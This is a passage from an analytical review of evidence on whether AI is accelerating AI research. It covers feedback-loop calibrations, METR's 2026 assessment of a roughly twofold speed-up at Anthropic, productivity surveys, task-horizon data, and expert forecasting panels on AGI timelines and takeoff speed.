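Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year, which gives returns of 1. The last term comes from a regression of ECI on the natural logarithm of training compute, which has a slope of about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise ECI as much as an equal gain in compute, so a tenfold gain in either adds about 15 points. Nobody has measured the middle term, the effect of each ECI point on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the product of the three terms to reach 1. Since 1 × 0.154 × 6.5 = 1, each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

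An extra ECI point takes about 17 per cent more efficiency (1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, when expressed as a logarithm). With returns of 1, that gain in efficiency takes an equal proportional gain in cumulative research. A new point therefore has to raise research effort by the same proportion for later points to keep arriving at the same pace, and by more for them to arrive faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold for a steady pace if adopting the newer model had made its research about 17 per cent more productive.

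Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the loop's strength from reported gains since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff now report working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. This gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

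This comparison is inexact because the fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure is very likely too high. The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Change to the calibration | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as at small scale | 0.21 |
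| Research input doubles each year instead of tripling | 0.89 |
| An ECI point takes twice as large a gain in ln(efficiency) | 0.28 |
| Staff work twice as fast with AI, not four times | 0.28 |
| Staff work 1.4 times as fast | 0.14 |
| Labour has only a third of the weight in research | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 1.13 |

Two of the changes take the loop past the threshold. The tenfold rate is a 2026 estimate by Ho that covers all software improvements, including those made after pretraining. The timing of the uplift is just as important, because an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than GPT-2 did.

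Slower growth in research input also strengthens the loop, but not enough to reach the threshold. The remaining changes weaken it, and some of them are at least as well supported as those that strengthen it. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. At a gain of 2, faster efficiency growth and late timing together reach the threshold, but neither does alone. The row on labour's weight is probably the most important correction, because faster staff don't supply more chips. It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that the loop fell short over this period, though the shortfall could have been anywhere from slight to very large.

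The assumption of steady growth is also becoming harder to defend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. That share can't have started above 1 per cent, so the effect on total research input may still have been small, but it can't remain so if the share keeps growing at that rate. Dividing one growth rate by another no longer gives r when inputs jump this abruptly.

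The calibration also leaves out other loops. Davidson and colleagues model one in which AI raises economic output, which funds more research. In another, AI can find ways to run trained models with less compute, allowing more copies to work at once. Cunningham and colleagues' equations add these contributions to the main loop, so together they would have to make up the missing 0.44. The economic loop is slower, and nobody has measured most of its terms.

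An experiment by METR provides some evidence on the inference loop. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Contributors to the project estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent speed-up. The agent's first improvements cost less than that, but its results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run, but it fits what Cunningham calls apple-picking, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and gain little from searching longer.

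### Naam's estimate, and Garicano and Imas's

In September 2026, Naam gave a much lower estimate of the loop's present strength, arguing that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With the fourfold uplift, Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies that the loop would need to be only 1.8 times as strong. The two estimates are closer than these figures suggest, because in the same formula a shortfall of five to ten times corresponds to staff working 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, which is near the lower end of METR's survey.

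Another method in Cunningham and colleagues' paper can give the same range. It accounts for both the number and the quality of AI researchers. Older data suggest that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more of them. The effect on total research effort is this gain multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. If that share is a tenth, the loop strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, and it would have to be five to ten times higher to reach the threshold with returns of 1. Companies would then have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI, and at the low end of the range even the whole budget would barely be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share.

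Naam still expects very fast progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he considers whether using many more agents could make up for a weak loop. He interprets the experiments as showing that agents running in parallel get through a list of problems sooner, but that adding agents does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and that this gain may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume that extra agents help far more. He too warns that the data are sparse and come mostly from agents not trained to run a research programme together.

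The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 post. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

That finding is plausible but doesn't decide the question, because Chan and colleagues already assume that ideas get harder to find and still argue for an explosion. Total spending is also an imperfect measure of research effort, because it includes spending on larger training runs, which improve models without any new ideas.

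A different reply is that the loop is changing too fast for past averages to be useful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous open problems in about three years. He thinks AI research shares the feature that made this possible, which is that a computer can check the answers. If he is right, the gain per ECI point could jump within a year or two. The comparison fits making code run faster, which takes minutes to check, better than it fits a new training method whose benefit appears only in a large and expensive run.

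Newer evidence from Anthropic also counts against the low estimates. METR found that progress there was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR reported no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic had the analysis of the bottlenecks removed from the public version. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to even faster-growing spending on computing power. A doubled pace would in any case be compatible with a loop strength below 1, because a weak loop still speeds up progress when outside inputs grow. The threshold concerns what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

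### The experiments and data that would help

AI companies added research labour and chips at the same time, so past data are a poor guide to what more labour could achieve without more chips. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill argued for testing this more directly through experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible experiment in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

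The survey is cheap but may not distinguish well between high and low values of σ. In the two-input formula from the section on growth theory, with equal weights, doubling one input raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, a difference few managers could detect. Increasing one input tenfold multiplies output by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 if σ is 2. An experiment with large differences between teams would therefore be much more informative than one with small differences, and it would be closer to the conditions of an intelligence explosion. It should also cover models of several sizes. If ideas found on small models keep working on large ones, Whitfill and Wu's more favourable result becomes more credible. If they don't, the count of frontier-sized experiments is the better measure.

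Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial to estimate the middle term of the calibration, the effect of extra AI capability on researchers' productivity. Most uplift studies compare working with AI to working without it, but the loop depends on how much a slightly better model helps compared with the current one. A company could measure this by giving some of its researchers a new model a few weeks before the others. A single ECI point might change productivity by 5 or 15 per cent, so the trial would have to be large, or the models several points apart.

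Cunningham and colleagues also ask for figures that the companies already have. These include the computing power used to train models since 2024, without which estimates of efficiency growth are guesses, and how the companies divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produced. Companies could share all of this without revealing how their algorithms work, though competitors would learn something from the budgets.

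Companies have begun to release a little data. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had changed over time and urged other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. It falls with more computing power as well as with better algorithms, so researchers can use these figures to estimate algorithmic progress only if they also know how much computing power went into each model.

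## What measurements inside AI companies show

AI companies know far more than outsiders about how much AI is speeding up their research, but many of the figures they publish come from asking their own staff, including the fourfold gain used to calibrate the feedback loop. An experiment METR ran in early 2025 shows how wrong such answers can be.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects and knew the code well. The programmers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

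The slowdown result is now out of date, because most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. People who know a project well also probably have the least to gain from help. The programmers' misjudgement of how AI affected their speed may be a more lasting problem. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, attributes part of that misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

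METR then started a larger trial, with about 40 developers according to its *Progress Report* (2025). In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that newer models probably do speed programmers up, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much. Heavy AI users were reluctant to take part, which probably biased the estimated speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times downwards. Such reluctance can hide a large gain. If AI makes half of a programmer's tasks four times as fast and does nothing for the rest, she works 1.6 times as fast overall. But if she keeps the faster tasks out of the trial because she refuses to do them by hand, the researchers will find no speed-up.

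### What the companies count

Companies can also count what their staff produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Merged code is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase, and a contributor is anyone who has written some in the past twelve months. In its August risk report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic attributed a "large majority" of its merged code to Claude.

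Kwa worked out how much more research eight times as much code might represent. His simplest formula is

U = M^β

where U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, M is the factor for code, and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one-half, U is 2.8. The answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would have moved most of their time out of coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce an eightfold rise, and U is 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, a 4.8-fold speed-up in coding is enough, and U is 2.9.

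The calculation's main weakness is that it treats every line of code as equally useful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same functions, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Some of the extra code may also do things that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. For instance, people at METR have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method as a single check. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

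A company speeds up less than its researchers do, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 for researchers makes the company only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes an uplift of 3.5. This may explain how Anthropic could report so much extra code and still write that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's pace. That statement appeared in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the new model's abilities and risks.

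In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, on its automation index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude carried out the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how they rate it could affect the whole series.

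Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The two published figures, 1 and 26 per cent, are consistent with a wide range of dates. A straight line through them reaches 95 per cent around the start of 2028, while an S-curve reaches it in March 2027. A high share also doesn't guarantee fast research, since the tasks left to people may be the slow ones.

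Anthropic has also used staff surveys to support some of its safety claims. Its February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey behind this argument provided little evidence because it had too few participants, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more important objection was that the argument did not account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

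The fourfold productivity figure drew similar criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that Anthropic had not disclosed what question the staff answered or how long they spent on it. Even accurate answers would not show how much faster the company as a whole was working. If every project has to wait for the same computing cluster, projects will finish only as fast as the cluster allows, even if every employee works four times as fast.

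### The acceleration METR measured

METR examined Anthropic's internal data directly for eleven weeks, from August to 29 October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency, computing power and staff numbers, and Anthropic's own analyses. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

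The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors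 do, which would make the comparison misleading.

A single jump in scores can also look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose scores rise by one point a month, but a new model adds six extra points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to the thirteen monthly scores rises by 1.7 points a month, although the rate was one point a month both before and after the jump. Claude Mythos Preview might have caused such a jump.

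The unreleased models count against the single-jump explanation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and whose training ended between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models. A single jump is harder to reconcile with several strong models in a row than with one, though these models cover only a few months.

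Anthropic's own figures had been moving in the same direction.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | "Well short of" a doubling |
| August | Public risk report | Significant, but less than twofold |
| August | Private version of the risk report | Central estimate just below 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
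| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| November | METR's assessment | 1.9 on the AECI |

The rows don't form a clean time series, because the April and August figures cover only the speed-up that Anthropic attributes to AI, while METR's 1.9 covers all causes. Anthropic wrote "at least" in September, so METR's later figure doesn't contradict it. The August wording is more troubling. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic ruled out a factor of 2 in its public report but said in the private one that it had plausibly exceeded that factor. Anthropic did think its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates"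 the acceleration.

All these figures concern what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. If models have improved less at work that is hard to specify, the AECI overstates the acceleration. But METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated gains in real use, so the direction of the error is uncertain. The team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and "around twice" is the majority view. That estimate also covers only one company, Anthropic, whose rate of improvement from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make almost any later rate look fast.

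### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster. That rules out the most obvious explanation other than AI assistance, but leaves several others, such as more computing power for experiments, more staff, better training data and good ideas people had without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure is a judgement by people who had seen the internal data, not the result of an experiment.

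AI progress could accelerate because people find a better method, without any feedback from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures had accelerated, and Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models explain little of METR's result, though, because OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, well within METR's baseline period.

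In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the jump in early 2026 was more likely to have come from a much larger model than from a feedback loop. Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that Anthropic had scaled up the model and so brought forward some future progress. If Todd is right, progress should slow after the jump, but the later internal models are evidence that it hasn't yet.

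In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cites Garicano and Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but who leave open how much AI contributed. METR has access to internal data, which is a reason to give more weight to its judgement of AI's contribution, but outsiders cannot see how it separated the effect of AI from the effect of a larger budget.

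Kwa's method allows a rough check, though this calculation is not METR's own. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it alone raises the pace to 1.72 times the old rate. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be about 2.7 times as productive to reach that pace. Kwa had estimated 2.5 from the code figures. The two estimates are consistent, although they apply to different months and the formula is itself a guess.

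Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If this were true of research labour as a whole, then by the same formula, the company would be nearly four times as fast, above the upper end of METR's range. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and individual gains are not the same as a gain for the company.

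The polls would also matter for the loop's threshold, at which each ECI point has to raise research effort by 16.6 per cent (about 15 per cent as a logarithm). The following arithmetic is likewise not METR's. At that rate, productivity doubles over about 4.5 points, so the reported doubling passes the threshold only if the internal model is less than 4.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The margin shrinks to about 1.5 points if labour has only a third of the weight in research, as in the earlier calibration. A lead that small seems unlikely for models released several months apart at a company moving at twice its old pace. This calculation also assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch's, and that the staff judged both models equally well.

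### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received new information. Progress could also continue without continuing to accelerate. METR does think there is a significant risk of faster acceleration, but it did not measure that risk.

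METR's 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, so it cannot show whether the pace was still rising at the end of that year or had settled at a higher level. The difference between Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 does not by itself show a rising pace either, because the two figures mostly cover the same months with different sets of models. Results from the next few models would be more informative, especially if METR measured them in the same way.

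How far the trend can be extended also depends on how Anthropic uses AI. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly as an assistant. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". An assistant can contribute only so much while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. If AI took over those tasks too, it could contribute more, and past data on assistance would be of little use for predicting what came next.

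The redactions matter most for the evidence on bottlenecks, because readers can compare the 1.9 with public benchmarks but have no similar way to check whether Anthropic is about to run short of useful experiments. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but it admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

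Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic's business and help other companies speed up too, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. His second reason is serious if a faster race is dangerous, but it applies much better to research methods than to totals such as staff numbers or the share of spending on AI agents. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace, and points out that OpenAI has published more.

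### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI published how often AI succeeded at its researchers' real tasks, by length of task, for each month from January to July 2026. Google published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and in November OpenAI extended its series and revised its method. From these figures, Naam calculates that AI completes 80 per cent of tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

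On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours. Naam uses ECI scores to predict horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real figures. He concludes that the benchmark projections are badly wrong about real research.

Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to the tasks. An expert in the relevant field may finish up to ten times as fast, and correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about threefold and fourfold.

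Stricter standards could account for much of the rest. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. If people rejected half of a model's work at every task length, the model would never reach an 80 per cent success rate, even if it passed every test. Rejections are probably rarer on very short tasks, so a real model would still have an 80 per cent horizon, but only at those lengths. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore very sensitive to small failures that automatic tests miss but a colleague would object to.

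AI with a short time horizon could still double the pace of research. Suppose a project consists of steps that take a researcher 15 minutes each, and AI gets four out of five right. The researcher spends three minutes checking each step and redoes the failures by hand. The average step now takes 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes of her time, so she works 2.5 times as fast, even though the AI can't reliably do tasks that would take her longer than 15 minutes. Real projects don't divide so neatly, and some errors take longer than three minutes to find. But the example matches what Anthropic's staff told METR, that the gains come mainly from assistance.

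Naam's data and METR's can therefore both be right about the present, but they lead to different expectations about when AI could run research by itself. A 16-minute horizon would have to double just over seven times to reach a 40-hour working week, which would take about two and a half years at four months per doubling and nearly five years at eight. Naam reports that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario.

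Those few months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. Researchers probably give AI harder tasks as it improves, so the success rate for tasks of a given length could stay flat even as the models get better. OpenAI could test for this by having each new model attempt the same sample of old research tasks, with the same people judging the results.

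## What surveys and forecasting panels say

Data from inside AI companies are consistent with more than one future, so forecasters also rely on what informed people expect. Several groups have collected these expectations, some by sending questionnaires to thousands of researchers and others by holding hour-long interviews with a few.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 per cent, from people who had published at six leading AI venues. The 2022 survey covered two venues and about 700 people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10 per cent,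 and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) notes that the forecasts assume science continues undisrupted. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching this point by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the next round, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

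All three revisions moved the date earlier, which may mean that researchers take in new evidence too slowly. But with only three revisions, chance alone would produce this pattern one time in eight if each were equally likely to go either way. The change of venues could also account for part of the biggest revision, between 2022 and 2023.

AI Impacts also asks respondents how likely it is that one argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. This is a stronger claim than an intelligence explosion in AI alone, because it covers technology in general. In 2016, 29 per cent of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 per cent gave it about even odds, and 50 per cent called it unlikely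 or quite unlikely. In 2023, slightly more than half gave it at least even odds.

Answers to another 2016 question suggest that most researchers expected a slower takeoff. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty.

It is unclear which way the choice of respondents biases these results. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which the survey took its addresses. Those researchers have seen unreleased models, but they also have money and careers tied to fast progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that such surveys may attract researchers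 who are optimistic about their field. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The latest answers are also out of date, because they are from December 2024, well before the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts words its timing question in two ways, asking some survey participants when machines will be able to do every task and others when every occupation will be fully automatable (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

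| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date given for tasks. Different people answer the two versions of the question, so no individual has contradicted himself, but the two groups come from the same population and their dates differ by more than half a century. Between 2016 and 2022, the two dates moved in opposite directions.

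The survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. One plausible reason is that people who get the occupation version consider particular jobs before giving a date, including the one they think will be automated last, and so have obstacles in mind. The gap has narrowed since 2022, but at 56 years it is still about three times as long as the 18 years between 2024 and 2042, the 2024 respondents' date for every task. Quoting 2042 without 2098, the date for every occupation, hides how much the forecast depends on the question's wording.

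Survey results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must fit a curve to each response and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers give 2035, 2045 and 2120 as their 50 per cent dates. The median date is 2045. But if they put the chance of success by 2045 at 70, 50 and 3 per cent, the average is 41 per cent, so an analyst who averages probabilities will report a 50 per cent date later than 2045.

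When terms are vague, respondents can disagree even about what already exists. Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 online survey in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that helps to build a better version of itself, which can then carry on with little human involvement. About 26 per cent said this already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent thought it would take between three and 25 years. The first and last groups almost certainly interpreted the description differently.

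### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly, which removes the noise that comes from surveying different people each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records on forecasting platforms and in tournaments.

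The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

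The 2050 date assumes that the milestone is reached this century, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only around 2057. That is fifteen years later than AI Impacts' 2042, although the panel's milestone sounds easier because it excludes physical work. However, the panel's question requires a product on sale and a majority who accept that it qualifies, and both could come well after the technology.

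Questions about what the panel will agree on are also easy to misread. In an earlier wave, experts estimated what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a description of rapid AI progress best matched events. Their average estimate was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after readers objected.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon can be checked sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it estimated at the time as 3 hours 6 minutes.

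An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original long-run rate, although METR had already reported much faster doubling since 2024. The same experts didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. At one doubling every seven months, it would come in the autumn of 2027, so the median answers imply that progress would slow sharply after 2026. Some panellists may instead have chosen a late date because they doubted that METR would still be measuring. Superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to the trend.

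### A threefold acceleration by 2029

Few surveys cover the speed of takeoff, as opposed to its date. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about speed. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

The event was a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR defined the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over the six years, for example, it would have grown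 a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year. The growth could come from more spending on chips as well as from better algorithms, and AI did not have to cause the acceleration.

The participants then gave forecasts on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 per cent. Much of the disagreement about acceleration was therefore about whether AI would get that good at research. Results on day-long tasks would have persuaded neither group, since many participants already expected AI to outperform people on them by 2027.

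Superforecasters and experts remained far apart on what an acceleration would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use in one year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent and the experts' was above 18 per cent. The two groups still disagreed widely when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Experts mostly took such an acceleration to imply AGI, whereas superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to limit its effects.

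The panel had eight experts, so the median lies between the fourth and fifth answers, and one person's change of mind can shift it. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. METR chose them partly for their experience in forecasting AI, work that tends to attract people who take fast progress seriously. METR calls the results suggestive.

These forecasts can't be scored directly against METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure is based on benchmark scores at one company over about a year, against a baseline that began in 2023. The pilot concerned effective compute over two years, against a baseline that began in 2018. Even if the measures were interchangeable, a year at 1.9 times the old pace would have to be followed by one at 4.1 times for the two-year average to reach three. An acceleration of this size in 2026 still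 makes the superforecasters' 8 per cent look low, but the event they were forecasting hasn't happened.

### What AI researchers said in interviews

Interviews can show why people hold such different expectations. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so earlier, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The team had invited 182 people, found through conference workshops, recommendations and papers on recursive self-improvement.

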